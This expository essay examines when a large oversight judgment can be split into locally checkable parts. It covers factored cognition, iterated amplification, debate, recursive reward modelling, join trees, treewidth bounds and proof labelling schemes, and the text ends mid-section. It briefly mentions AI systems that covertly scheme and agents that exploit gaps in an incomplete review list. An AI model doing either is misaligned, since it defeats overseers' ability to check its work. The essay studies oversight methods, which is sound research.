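# When a Large Oversight Judgment Can Be Split into Locally Checkable Parts

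## What it means to split a judgment into parts

Factored cognition means splitting a hard thinking task into many small, mostly independent tasks, so that each worker needs only a little context. The term comes from *Factored Cognition*, a project that the non-profit research organisation Ought presented in 2018. Several proposals for supervising AI systems depend on the idea, in the hope that a person can judge work a piece at a time when it is too large to judge as a whole. An accountant can check a long sum line by line, but it is much less obvious that anyone could check the pacing of a novel that way.

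### The supervision problem

To train an AI system, or to trust its work, someone has to be able to tell good work from bad. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) ranks tasks by how hard that is. In the easiest tasks, such as labelling a picture, a person can demonstrate the right behaviour. In harder ones, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip, the person cannot do the task but can recognise success. In still harder ones, the flaws are so subtle that the person needs someone else to point them out. That criticism may have flaws that someone else must point out in turn, and so on. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) uses "beyond human scale" for tasks that a single person can neither perform nor take in well enough to judge, such as managing the security of a large computer network.

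In 2018 this was mostly a worry about the future. It has since become an everyday problem in software because there is too much code for people to read. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. They expect the volume of code to overwhelm human reviewers long before the code is too hard for experts to understand. They also know of no documented case in which a leading AI company uses a scalable oversight protocol in production, meaning a formal procedure for applying limited human judgment to work that exceeds it. As far as the public record shows, then, the schemes for splitting up judgments are still proposals.

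### A code review as a tree

Suppose an AI agent submits a change to the software of an online shop: 6,000 lines across 80 files. The claim for review is "this change is safe to adopt". No reviewer can hold all of it in mind, so someone splits the claim into smaller statements, or subclaims: the new checkout code works as described, the new login code works as described, the reorganised database keeps every old order, and the change opens no security hole. Each of these is still too big, so someone keeps splitting them until a reviewer can settle each statement in a few minutes. One such statement might be "this forty-line function returns the login time limit in seconds".

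The claim, its subclaims, their subclaims and so on form a *decomposition tree*. The statements at the bottom, which a person or a trusted checker judges directly, are its *leaves*. The tree's *width*, q, is the number of subclaims per split, and its *depth*, d, is the number of levels of splitting. If every split has the same width, the tree has q^d leaves, so a tree with q = 10 and d = 3 has 1,000. Splitting makes each judgment small but doesn't reduce the total work, and reading 1,000 leaves with their descriptions may well take longer than reading the change once.

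Splitting a judgment also requires an *aggregator*, a rule for combining the answers into a verdict. For the safety of a code change, the natural rule is "all true", since one serious bug makes the change unsafe. Other judgments need "most true", or a person to weigh the answers against each other.

A *local check* looks at one part and a bounded amount of context, such as the forty lines and a paragraph about their purpose. *Context loss* is an error that arises because someone judges a part without information found elsewhere. Suppose the login function used to return its time limit in milliseconds and now returns it in seconds. That matches its description, so it passes. A function in the checkout code reads the same number as milliseconds, which matches its own description, so it passes too. Every leaf is true and the aggregator reports that the change is safe, but the shop logs its customers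 out after 1.8 seconds instead of half an hour.

Code reviewers have to balance the risks of large and small changes. Large changes impose a heavy mental load and make reviewers worse at detecting defects, according to *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026). But *Does Order Matter?* (2026) describes a trade-off, because a very small change can leave the reviewer without enough context to judge how files depend on each other.

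AI reviewers have related difficulties. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) traced bugs that people had confirmed and fixed back to the changes that introduced them, then gave those changes to AI review agents without telling them that there was a bug. On 1,000 changes from 98 open-source projects, the best agent caught 71.9% of the bugs within its top five comments. Agents did worse on larger changes and on bugs that require reasoning across distant pieces of code. On 800 further tasks from one company's private code, performance dropped by as much as 25.5%, partly because fewer of those bugs could be seen from the changed lines alone. The agents could search the whole project for context but had to look in the right place, whereas a reviewer confined to a strict local check cannot search beyond the part it is given.

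### What the main proposals assume about splitting

Ought introduces factored cognition with a thought experiment. You have fifteen minutes to answer a question, and you may delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself, who also have fifteen minutes each but work so fast that their answers seem to arrive instantly. Each copy then gets 100 assistants of its own, and so on. Ought asks which questions would still be out of reach. The assumption is that workers "who don't know the big picture" can jointly produce something that requires it. A later tutorial, also called *Factored Cognition*, adds that when a system reasons in small, explicit steps, people can supervise those steps as well as the final result.

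*Iterated amplification*, proposed by Christiano and colleagues, turns the thought experiment into a training method. A person H breaks a question into subquestions, gives these to several copies of an AI system X, and composes an answer from the replies. To compare two designs for a city's transit system, for example, H might ask about usefulness, cost and risks, and then split cost into construction, maintenance and disruption. The notation for this team is Amplify^H(X). X then learns to produce the team's answers by itself, the improved X replaces the old copies, and the cycle repeats. At first X answers at random, so H has no useful help and can answer only easy questions. X learns to answer those, which lets H attempt slightly harder ones.

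The key assumption is that a person can coordinate several copies of X so that they do better than one copy. The teamwork need not be efficient, because even a team that is only 10% better gives X something to learn from. Questions about a very large body of material require a stronger assumption. Christiano and colleagues hope that H can split such a question into pieces that depend on less and less of the material, until each piece concerns only isolated facts.

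If X imitated the team perfectly in every round, the process would approach an ideal called *HCH*, a recursive abbreviation of "Humans Consulting HCH". In HCH, a person can put questions to copies of themselves, who can consult further copies, and so on without end. Each round of amplification adds roughly one level of depth. Nobody proposes to build HCH, but it lets us consider whether such a tree of people would answer well separately from how closely a trained system can imitate it. For the tree to answer well, each person in it has to find a useful way to split their question after seeing very little, and whatever a copy learns has to fit into the message it sends back.

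*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes *recursive reward modelling*, which splits up the evaluation of work. In plain reward modelling, one model learns to predict how a user would rate an outcome, and an agent then trains to score well by that model. In the recursive version, agents from earlier rounds help the user rate the next agent. A user rating a fantasy novel might get a plot summary from one assistant, a grammar check from another and notes on the characters from a third. The method assumes that rating work is easier than producing it. The split must also be exhaustive, because the new agent may push any omitted aspect in an arbitrary direction. If the shop's review list has no entry for security, the review may miss security holes, and an agent that trains against that list also has no reason to avoid making them. The paper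 suggests letting one agent propose the split and another criticise what it omits. It leaves open whether the mistakes of early agents grow or shrink over later rounds.

In *debate*, two AI agents argue in front of a human judge, and each tries to win. In the shop example, one agent asserts that the change is safe and lists its subclaims. The opponent disputes one of them, the first agent splits that one further, and they continue until they reach a leaf that the judge can settle. The judge settles only one of the tree's 1,000 leaves. The reason for the answer is still the entire tree, but Irving and colleagues argue that a single path through it is evidence about the rest if strong opponents choose the path. Their argument depends on the central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". For splitting, this means that the opponent can find the faulty part and that the judge can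 settle a statement in isolation. They suspect that people would make more mistakes if they could follow only three statements at a time in a debate of 100, even though the mathematics allows it. Later researchers designed debate protocols with proofs about when the honest side wins.

### A good split may exist without anyone finding it

Discussions of these proposals often conflate two hypotheses. The *existence hypothesis* is that every claim of the relevant kind has a decomposition tree whose leaves a person can judge correctly, and an aggregator that combines those judgments into the right verdict. The *finding hypothesis* is that a person or machine can produce such a tree with the time and knowledge available.

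There is a tree that catches the time-limit bug. Adding the subclaim "every function that reads the time limit treats it as seconds" makes each such function an easy leaf. Anyone who already knows about the bug can write that subclaim, but a reviewer who lists the subclaims beforehand has to think of units, currencies, time zones and any other inconsistency between two files that might go unnoticed.

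In mathematics too, checking the steps of a proof can be easier than finding them. If you multiply the primes in any finite list together and add one, every prime factor of the result is missing from the list, so there are infinitely many primes. A pupil can check each step, but far fewer pupils, given only the question, would think to look for a way to construct a prime missing from a given list.

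The proposals rely on the two hypotheses to different degrees. In plain amplification, a person has to find the subquestions. Irving and colleagues point out that debate can work even when good subquestions are superhumanly hard to invent, because powerful agents invent them. They add that amplification could gain the same advantage by training its questioner as an adversary. For HCH, finding good subquestions looks like the harder part. Someone who works on a problem for months keeps revising the questions as the answers come in, while a person with fifteen minutes can do this very few times. A large enough tree of people could in principle try every possible split, but people disagree about whether any trained system could imitate such a vast search.

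Some judgments may not split into parts that are all easy to check. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute consider the task of estimating whether a new AI system is scheming, meaning that it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden goal. One subquestion would be how relevant a particular experiment is to that estimate. Experts may well disagree about the answer, and splitting the question further would not obviously make it easy. Bowkis and colleagues think splitting still helps as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they consider it an open question how often that holds in AI safety research.

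### Three questions and the evidence on them

In the shop example, every leaf was true but the verdict was false. A split in which correct parts guarantee a correct whole is called an *exact decomposition*, and we can state mathematically when one exists.

The number of parts a reviewer must check depends on whether an error in a single part can make the whole judgment wrong, and on whether the reviewer has help finding it, such as an opponent in a debate. If one part out of 1,000 is false, a reviewer who checks 50 at random has a 5% chance of seeing it. If 100 are false, a random sample of 50 will include at least one of them more than 99% of the time.

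If a judgment is split into 1,000 parts and a reviewer gets each one right 99.9% of the time, with independent mistakes, the chance of getting them all right is about 37%. Real mistakes are rarely independent, and that can matter more than how many there are. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers that each suggest a new system is not scheming. Together the papers look like overwhelming evidence, but if all ten share one untested assumption, they may fail together. Bowkis and colleagues think no existing oversight protocol deals with this problem satisfactorily.

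A theorem holds with certainty only for the situation it describes, and theorems in this field usually replace the human judge with an idealized one. For instance, Irving and colleagues prove that with perfect play and a judge limited to fast computations, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time. They call this an analogy and leave the behaviour of human judges to experiment.

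Experiments have real people or AI models act as the judge on tasks small enough to score. A success supports both hypotheses, though only for that task. A failure is harder to interpret, because there may have been no good split, or the participants may not have found one. It also matters who did the splitting. When Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network, a hand-written algorithm took the place of the person. They say that the results "don't shed any light on whether humans can decompose interesting real world tasks". Ought's later experiments used people.

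Real projects involve large tasks, high stakes and years of trial and error, which the experiments lack. But nobody repeats the same project without the splitting, and the projects that become famous tend to be the ones where somebody found a split that worked. The people on them also talk to each other. When a mathematician or a programmer asks a colleague what they meant, the check is no longer local, so the project's success is weaker evidence about workers who see only their own part.

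## Theorems on when local answers combine exactly into the whole

The login and checkout functions in the shop example share one fact, the unit of the time limit, which neither statement under review mentions. Suppose each reviewer instead fills in a table with the units under which their function behaves correctly. The login table contains only "seconds" and the checkout table only "milliseconds". No unit appears in both, so comparing the tables reveals the bug even though neither reviewer has read the other's code. Between the 1960s and the 1990s, probability theorists, database researchers and statisticians worked out when tables about parts are enough to answer a question about the whole.

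### The rules that make local computation exact

In *Local Computations with Probabilities on Graphical Structures and Their Application to Expert Systems*, Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter (1988) showed how a computer can calculate exact probabilities for medical diagnosis by working on small overlapping groups of variables and passing summaries between them. Their small example has eight yes/no variables, among them whether a patient smokes, has bronchitis or has recently visited Asia. A computer could list all 256 combinations of these variables, but a realistic system has far too many to list, and their method doesn't need the full list.

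Shenoy and Shafer (1990), in *Axioms for Probability and Belief-Function Propagation*, identified what makes this possible. They start with tables, each about some set of variables, and two operations. *Combination*, φ ⊗ ψ, merges a table φ on the variables s with a table ψ on the variables t into one table on all the variables in s or t. *Marginalization*, φ↓t, reduces a table to the variables in t by summarizing over the rest. Local computation is exact if the operations obey three axioms:

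1. The order of combination makes no difference: φ ⊗ ψ = ψ ⊗ φ, and (φ ⊗ ψ) ⊗ χ = φ ⊗ (ψ ⊗ χ).
2. Variables can be dropped in stages: if r ⊆ t ⊆ s, then (φ↓t)↓r = φ↓r.
3. To find out what ψ implies about the variables s, a summary of ψ on the shared variables is enough: (φ ⊗ ψ)↓s = φ ⊗ ψ↓(s∩t).

The third axiom matters most because it lets a reviewer forget everything about a part except its consequences for the variables it shares with other parts.

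Probabilities obey the axioms, with multiplication as combination and addition as marginalization. Lists of permitted combinations also obey them, where combining means keeping the rows that agree, and so do total costs, where combining means adding and marginalizing means taking the minimum. Majority verdicts don't obey them. For example, nine judgments might fall into three groups: yes-yes-no, yes-yes-no and no-no-no. Two of the three groups have a yes majority, so a majority of majorities gives yes, although five of the nine judgments are no. Adding the groups' yes and no counts instead gives the correct answer. A "most true" aggregator can therefore work over several levels of a decomposition tree only if the levels pass on more than verdicts.

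### Message passing on a join tree

The axioms allow parts to be summarized, and a *join tree* determines where to send the summaries. Its nodes are the parts, each with its set of variables. The tree must have the *running intersection property*, which means that if two parts share a variable, every part on the path between them also contains it. Without this property, a summary could drop a variable that a part further along the path still uses.

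Suppose a company has 100 servers in a row and wants to count the ways to restart some of them tonight without restarting any two neighbours together. There are 2^100 ways to choose which servers restart, more than 10^30, which is too many to check one by one. But the rule splits into 99 parts, one for each pair of neighbours, and these parts form a join tree in the shape of a chain. Each part has a table with four rows, and the rule allows three of them.

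The computation starts at one end. If server 2 stays up, server 1 can either stay up or restart, so there are two ways; if server 2 restarts, there is one. The first part sends this pair of numbers, (2, 1), as its message. The second part combines the message with its own table and gets three ways if server 3 stays up and two if it restarts. The next messages are (5, 3) and (8, 5), and at the far end the last two numbers add up to about 927 quintillion schedules. The computed count is exact, and no step used more than two servers and two numbers. A second sweep in the opposite direction gives every part the right answer for its own variables, such as the share of schedules in which server 50 restarts. The two sweeps take 196 messages in total.

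The procedure is the same on a branching tree. Once a part has received messages from all its neighbours except one, it combines them with its own table, reduces the result to the variables it shares with the remaining neighbour, and sends the reduced result to that neighbour.

### Three parts that fit in pairs but not together

Three backup jobs, A, B and C, must each run on either Monday or Tuesday night, and no two may run on the same night. Each job has a yes/no variable for whether it runs on Monday, so the rule is that every two of these variables must differ.

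One reviewer checks A and B and finds two schedules that work. A second finds two for B and C, and a third finds two for A and C. Their tables agree wherever they overlap, because each job can run on either night in both tables that include it. But no schedule works for all three jobs, because two of them must fall on the same night.

Using probabilities doesn't help. Suppose each pair's table gives a 50% chance to each of its two working schedules. Every table then gives each job a 50% chance of running on Monday, so the tables still agree. But in any actual schedule for three jobs, at most two of the three pairs differ, so the three pairs' probabilities of differing can add up to at most 2, while in the tables they add up to 3. Even 70% for each pair would be impossible, since the total would be 2.1.

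The three parts overlap in a ring here, so the running intersection property fails. In any tree connecting them, one part lies between the other two and does not contain the variable those two share.

Beeri, Fagin, Maier and Yannakakis (1983), in *On the Desirability of Acyclic Database Schemes*, proved that rings of this kind are the only obstacle. In their setting, the parts are database tables that share some columns. Tables are *pairwise consistent* if every two contain the same entries in their shared columns, and *globally consistent* if all are extracts from a single table. Pairwise consistency guarantees global consistency exactly when the parts have a join tree. Researchers call such a structure *acyclic*.

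One direction of the proof resembles message passing. The construction starts with any row of any table and works outwards through the join tree, adding from each neighbouring table a row that agrees on the shared columns. Such a row exists because the two tables are consistent. It cannot contradict a row chosen earlier, because any column the new table shares with the earlier tables also appears in the neighbour through which the construction reached it. In the other direction, for every structure without a join tree one can construct tables, like those for the backup jobs, that are consistent in pairs but impossible to satisfy together. Some tables on a cyclic structure can be satisfied together, as the backup jobs can with three nights instead of two, but checking the overlaps cannot in general distinguish these from tables that conflict.

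A structure can be tested for acyclicity by repeatedly deleting any variable that occurs in only one part and any part that lies entirely inside another. The structure is acyclic if nothing remains. In the ring of backup jobs, nothing can be deleted, because every variable occurs in two parts and no part lies inside another. Adding one part that contains A, B and C makes the structure acyclic, because the three pairs then lie inside it. In a review, this means somebody has to look at all three jobs together.

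Vorob'ev had proved the corresponding theorem for probabilities in 1962, in *Consistent Families of Measures and Their Extensions*. When the structure is acyclic, probability tables that agree on their overlaps always fit some joint distribution, but for every cyclic structure some set of agreeing tables fits none. For two parts {A, B} and {B, C}, one such distribution is P(a, b, c) = P(a, b) · P(b, c) / P(b). It is usually not the only one, because the tables don't specify how A and C depend on each other once B is fixed. Consistent parts in an acyclic structure therefore guarantee that some whole fits them, but not that it is unique or that any of the tables is true.

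### Treewidth measures the cost of overlap

Merging enough parts makes any structure acyclic, but in the extreme case one part contains everything and nothing is local. *Treewidth* measures how much merging a structure needs. A *tree decomposition* is a tree of groups of variables such that every original part fits inside some group and the running intersection property holds. Its width is the size of the largest group minus one, and the structure's treewidth is the smallest width of any tree decomposition. A chain has treewidth 1, a ring has treewidth 2, and k variables that all interact with each other have treewidth k − 1.

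If each variable has v possible values, a group of w + 1 variables needs a table with v^(w+1) rows, so the total number of rows grows exponentially with the width but only in proportion to the number of groups. The 100 servers in a chain need 99 tables of four rows, or 396 rows in all. If the same 100 servers form a 10 by 10 grid, where each one interacts with the servers beside, above and below it, the treewidth rises to 10. The best decomposition then has tables of 2^11 = 2,048 rows, and a sweep across the grid uses 90 of them, about 184,000 rows in all. A computer can handle that easily, but a person who judges one row a minute would need about 3,000 hours, compared with under seven for the chain. On a 30 by 30 grid each table has over two billion rows, while a chain of 900 servers needs only 3,596 rows in all.

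The difference grows with the number of values each variable can take. With ten values instead of two, each table for the chain has 100 rows and each table for the 10 by 10 grid has 100 billion.

Someone also has to find a good decomposition, and computing treewidth is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient general algorithm for it. This is another example of the gap between the existence and finding hypotheses, and here we can define "a good split" precisely.

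### Counting the same evidence twice

Passing messages around a ring as if it were a tree avoids the merging, but the result is not guaranteed to be exact. Suppose we have three yes/no questions about whether the login code, the checkout code and the database code are sound. For each pair of questions, a table gives weight 0.9 to matching answers and 0.1 to differing ones. A test of the login code then favours "sound" by 4 to 1, or 80%. The pair tables treat yes and no alike, so the exact probability that the login code is sound remains 80%.

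Message passing gives a different result. The login part sends the evidence to the checkout part, where it arrives as a 74% probability of "sound". It reaches the database part as 69% and returns to the login part as 65%. The same evidence also travels around the ring the other way and returns as a second 65%. The login part combines these two messages with its own 4 to 1 odds as if they were independent, and its probability rises to 93%. If the messages keep going round, the probability settles at 96%, although there has been only one test. Merging all three questions into one group gives the correct 80%.

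Bowkis and colleagues give an example of a related error, in which ten research papers share one untested assumption. A reader who multiplies the papers' evidence together counts that assumption ten times.

Message passing is still a useful approximation on structures with cycles, and engineers use it to decode error-correcting codes. Weiss proved in 2000 that on a single ring of yes/no variables, the resulting probabilities are too extreme but on the correct side of 50%. That guarantee doesn't help an overseer decide whether the risk of a disaster is 4% or 20%, since both are below 50%. On larger structures, message passing may give poor answers or never converge.

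### Whether some other method could avoid the cost

The join tree method requires a lot of computation when treewidth is high. Several theorems show that no cleverer method can avoid this, under assumptions from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require.

The clique problem is to find, among n people, k who all know each other. Trying every group of k takes about n^k steps. Under the assumption FPT ≠ W[1], no algorithm can solve the problem in F(k) · n^c steps, where F may be any computable function but c must stay the same for every k. Grohe, Schwentick and Segoufin (2001) used this assumption to prove that bounded treewidth is necessary for deciding in polynomial time whether the tables fit together. Their result applies to any family of structures that a computer can list, in which each part has two variables and may have any table. Grohe (2007), in *The Complexity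 of Homomorphism and Constraint Satisfaction Problems Seen from the Other Side*, extended this to a broader classification based on the treewidth that remains after redundant parts are removed.

A grid shows why. Suppose we want to find k people who all know each other. In a k by k grid, each cell (i, j) holds candidates for the i-th and j-th members of the group. The two must know each other, except on the diagonal, where the cell holds the same person twice. Neighbours in a row must agree on the first person, and neighbours in a column on the second. Every rule then concerns one cell or two neighbouring cells, and the grid can be filled in if and only if such a group, called a clique, exists. A method that solved all grids quickly would also find cliques quickly. By a theorem of Robertson and Seymour, every structure with a large enough treewidth contains a large grid in a suitable sense,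 so the same difficulty extends to structures of large treewidth.

Other results were more precise but assumed more. Marx (2010), in *Can You Beat Treewidth?*, showed that no algorithm can bring the exponent much below the treewidth t for any family of structures with unbounded treewidth. Specifically, a running time of f(G) · n^o(t/log t) is impossible, where f(G) depends only on the structure G, n is the size of the input, and o(t/log t) is any function that grows more slowly than t/log t. Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag (2010), in *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks*, extended this to the Bayesian networks that Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter had studied. Both results assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which is unproven.

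### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

3-SAT is another problem about whether local conditions fit together. Given n true/false variables and a list of conditions on three variables each, the task is to decide whether all the conditions can hold at once. ETH is the hypothesis, proposed by Impagliazzo and Paturi in 1999, that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released an algorithm that needs about 2^O(n log log n/√log n) steps, together with a machine-checked proof of a slightly weaker bound that also refutes ETH. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, a blog by two complexity theorists, adds that the strong version of the hypothesis, SETH, is also false. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) contains a separate refutation that one of the company's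 internal models discovered, also with a formal proof. A month later, Cook (2026) reported a simpler refutation in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

The improvement has no practical effect so far. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the faster version of OpenAI's algorithm is still an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and conditions, far more than any computer could store. But theorems that assume ETH no longer have a true premise. Their bounds may still be correct, as Computational Complexity points out, but they now need another justification.

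| Claim about treewidth t | Original assumption | Position after October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No polynomial-time method for any family with unbounded t (Grohe and colleagues) | FPT ≠ W[1] | Stands on that assumption |
| For every such family, the exponent must grow nearly as fast as t (Marx) | ETH | Has lost its support |
| The same for inference in Bayesian networks (Kwisthout and colleagues) | ETH | Has lost its support |
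| Independent Set needs more than 2^o(t) steps | ETH | Recovered from FPT ≠ W[1], with a technical condition |
| Chromatic Number needs more than 2^o(t log t) steps | ETH | Recovered from FPT ≠ W[1], with the same condition |

Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, worked out the last two rows, among many others. Independent Set asks for a large group of points in a network with no links between them, and Chromatic Number asks for the fewest colours needed so that linked points never share one. Such a recovery works because choosing k people out of n takes about k · log₂ n yes/no decisions. Suppose someone could solve problems with p such decisions in 2^h(p) steps, where h(p)/p shrinks toward zero as p grows. For any k, once p is large enough, h(p) is below p/k, which is log₂ n, so 2^h(p) is at most n. That would give a fast clique algorithm of the kind FPT ≠ W[1]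 rules out. The technical condition is that one can compute how large p must be.

ETH implies FPT ≠ W[1], so the refutation of ETH removes one reason to believe this weaker assumption, but nobody has refuted the weaker assumption itself. It has also been useful in practice. In *Pure Nash Equilibria in Graphical Games of Bounded Width Revisited*, Lu (2026) considers games in which each player has up to α strategies and is affected by at most Δ others. The natural algorithm takes about α^((Δ+1)t) steps, where t is the treewidth. A 2015 paper had claimed α^O(t), which would remove Δ from the exponent. Lu found that the 2015 algorithm was flawed and that any algorithm with that running time would imply FPT = W[1]. A smaller improvement is possible. With two strategies, three influences per player and a treewidth of 10, it reduces the exponential factor in the running time from about a trillion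 to about a billion.

Assuming FPT ≠ W[1] does not give a precise exponent. Pilipczuk (2017) told students in *ETH and SETH lower bounds* that this assumption "seems too weak" to separate running times such as n^O(√k) and n^O(k). For a structure with treewidth 100, the exponents would be roughly 10 and roughly 100.

Two other hypotheses fill part of the gap. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) returns to the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which only rules out reducing the exponent from L, the length of the input, to a fixed lower power such as L^0.99, and so is compatible with the new algorithms. The paper shows that many old bounds still hold under this hypothesis in a slightly weaker form. For example, Chromatic Number still cannot be solved in 2^O(t^0.99) steps, and the treewidth of a network with n points cannot be computed in 2^O(n^0.99). Marx's theorem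 is harder to recover this way because it allows an arbitrary extra factor f(G). The usual argument uses larger structures as the formula grows, but f may increase so quickly that the structures have to grow extremely slowly, and then the saving never amounts to a fixed power.

The *k × k Clique Hypothesis* is a better fit. It states that no algorithm can solve the version of the clique problem with k rows of k candidates and one choice per row in only 2^o(k log k) steps. Molter reports that it implies no algorithm can find k-cliques in F(k) · n^o(k) steps. Together with the translation from cliques to grids, this means that on k by k grids, whose treewidth is k, the exponent must grow in proportion to the treewidth. The hypothesis thus supports a bound of Marx's kind for grids, though not his theorem about every family. It was first stated as an assumption only weeks ago. Brunner and colleagues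 note that a new clique algorithm from November does not contradict it, since that algorithm improves only the constant in the exponent.

The refutation changes little for someone designing a review process. It is still very likely that no general method can combine heavily overlapping parts efficiently. We are less sure how fast the required work has to grow.

### What a split judgment needs

A decomposition tree is not automatically a join tree, because leaves on distant branches may share facts. In the shop example, the login and checkout functions sit on different branches but both depend on the unit of the time limit. For the tree to have the running intersection property, that unit must appear in every claim on the path between them. The person who combines the answers where the branches meet needs to receive "correct if the limit is in seconds" from one side and "correct if it is in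 milliseconds" from the other, because two answers of just "correct" would not reveal the conflict.

Passing on shared information in full can require a very large table. A part that shares three yes/no facts with its neighbour sends up to eight rows, and one that shares 20 may need over a million. People don't write such tables, but when few of the combinations matter, they can often express them briefly, as in "correct as long as times are in seconds and prices include tax".

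Some overlap is easy to remove. If the company decides that all times are in seconds, the unit is no longer a variable, and each reviewer can check a function against the rule without consulting anyone else. This works even for a fact that touches all 80 files. An undecided fact that every part shares also adds little work, because it adds only one variable to each group. The work grows steeply when many different facts link many different parts, as in the grid.

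Thorup proved in 1998 that the control flow of structured programs, which avoid arbitrary jumps, has low treewidth. Control flow is the order in which the steps inside a function can run, and dependencies between the files of a large project can be much more interconnected. For many other judgments, nobody has listed the variables. The pacing of a novel depends on how each chapter reads after all the earlier ones, so an accurate list of overlaps might connect every chapter to every other, and the smallest exact group would then be the whole book.

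The theorems also assume that each reviewer fills in their own table correctly, though real judgments are noisy, and that someone has listed every shared fact. If the unit of the time limit is missing from both tables, the remaining overlaps may form a join tree and every message may be correct, but the reviewers will still miss the bug. Attaching certificates to the parts can expose a false claim in some local check even where the overlaps are cyclic, but it doesn't catch errors that depend on a fact missing from the list.

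## Theorems on when checking every part settles the whole

The three backup jobs that fitted together in pairs but not as a whole become easy to review once somebody proposes a schedule that assigns each job a night. The reviewer of each pair only has to check that the two nights differ, and if all three pairs pass, the schedule works. The pairs still form a ring, but every reviewer now checks the same schedule, whereas before, each pair's table could rely on a different one. A proposed answer can therefore be checked locally in some cases where it can't be computed locally. Researchers in distributed computing, who study networks of computers that communicate only with their neighbours, have worked out when this is possible and how much extra information it takes.

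### Labels that neighbours can check

Naor and Stockmeyer defined the *locally checkable labelling* in *What Can Be Computed Locally?* (1993). It consists of a radius r, a finite set of labels and a finite list of permitted neighbourhoods. A labelled network is correct if every node's neighbourhood, out to distance r, is on the list. For the backup jobs, the radius is 1, the labels are Monday and Tuesday, and the list contains every neighbourhood in which the job at the centre has a different label from the jobs around it.

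A labelling that is easy to check may still be hard to find. Linial had already proved that computers in a ring cannot give themselves three colours, with no two neighbours alike, in a fixed number of rounds of messages that works for rings of every size. However, the number of rounds needed grows so slowly with the size of the ring that it hardly matters in practice. Naor and Stockmeyer proved that no algorithm can decide, for every locally checkable labelling, whether some constant-time method finds it, even when a correct labelling always exists. So no general procedure can determine how wide the gap between the existence and finding hypotheses is here.

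Most claims about a whole network are not locally checkable as they stand. *Introduction to local certification* (Feuilloley, 2019) gives the example of claiming that a network is a path, a single line of computers with two ends. If the network is really a ring, every computer has two neighbours, just like a computer in the middle of a long path, so a checker that raises an alarm in the ring would also raise a false one in the path. Giving the computers unique names doesn't help. Cutting the ring at one link gives a path, and cutting it at a distant link gives another. Whatever a checker sees in the ring, names included, also occurs in at least one of these paths, where it must not raise an alarm.

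### Certificates from an untrusted source

Korman, Kutten and Peleg dealt with this problem by giving each node a short note, or *certificate*. In their *proof labelling schemes*, a powerful and untrusted prover writes the certificates. A checker at each node then looks at its own certificate, its neighbours' certificates and its own part of the network, and accepts or rejects. A scheme needs two properties:

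- *Completeness*: if the claim is true, some set of certificates makes every checker accept.
- *Soundness*: if the claim is false, at least one checker rejects, whatever the certificates contain.

The aggregator is "all true", so one objection is enough to reject the claim. Feuilloley explains that this rule comes from research on networks that repair themselves after faults, where a single alarm can trigger a restart. In *Locally Checkable Proofs*, Göös and Suomela (2011) contrast certificates with *advice*, extra information that the nodes can trust without checking. They also let each checker see a fixed distance beyond its immediate neighbours.

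For the path, the prover can number the computers by their distance from one end. Computer 0 must have only one neighbour. Every other computer must have one neighbour with the next lower number and, unless it is the far end, one with the next higher number. In a ring, the computer with the smallest number has two neighbours and neither has a lower number, so its checker rejects.

### Two colours with one bit each

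Suppose the claim is that we can divide the computers into two groups so that every link joins computers from different groups. The prover writes a single bit on each computer, 0 for one group and 1 for the other. Each checker accepts if all its neighbours have the opposite bit.

In a ring of six computers, every checker accepts the bits 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. In a ring of five, the prover can write 0, 1, 0, 1 on the first four, but the fifth computer then lies between a 1 and a 0, so either bit causes a clash. Every other choice also produces a clash, because if every checker accepted, the bits would be a correct division into two groups, which a ring of five does not have. This argument proves soundness. The three backup jobs form a ring of three, so any certificates for them produce a clash.

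The prover does all the searching. With three colours instead of two, the search can be extremely hard, because deciding whether a network has a three-colouring is NP-complete. Checking a three-colouring still takes only two bits per computer, with each computer comparing its colour with its neighbours' colours.

### A spanning tree with a name and a distance

A *spanning tree* is a selection of links that connects every node without forming a loop. A company might mark some of its network cables as the backbone and claim that they form such a tree. The prover picks one computer as the root, then writes on each computer the root's name and that computer's distance from the root along marked links. Each checker applies three rules:

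1. The root name is the same on all neighbouring computers, including those across unmarked links.
2. If the distance is 0, the root name is the computer's own name, and every neighbour across a marked link has distance 1.
3. If the distance is some larger number d, exactly one neighbour across a marked link has distance d − 1, and any others across marked links have d + 1.

Six computers, A to F, form a ring in which every link is marked except the one between F and A. With A as the root, the distances are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and every computer accepts.

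Now suppose all six links are marked, so the backbone contains a loop. The prover might try the distances 0, 1, 2, 3, 2, 1. Computer D, at distance 3, has two neighbours at distance 2, so its checker rejects. The same happens in any loop, because a computer with the largest distance in the loop has two loop neighbours, neither of which can have a larger distance, and the rules allow at most one neighbour with a smaller distance.

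The other possible fault is a gap. Suppose the links C–D and F–A are both unmarked, leaving two separate pieces. Each piece needs a computer with distance 0, since rule 3 requires every other computer to have a neighbour closer to the root. Suppose A is the root of the first piece and D has distance 0 in the second. If D's certificate contains the name A, it breaks rule 2. If it contains the name D, the names must change across some link on the way from A to D, and the checkers at both ends of that link detect the difference.

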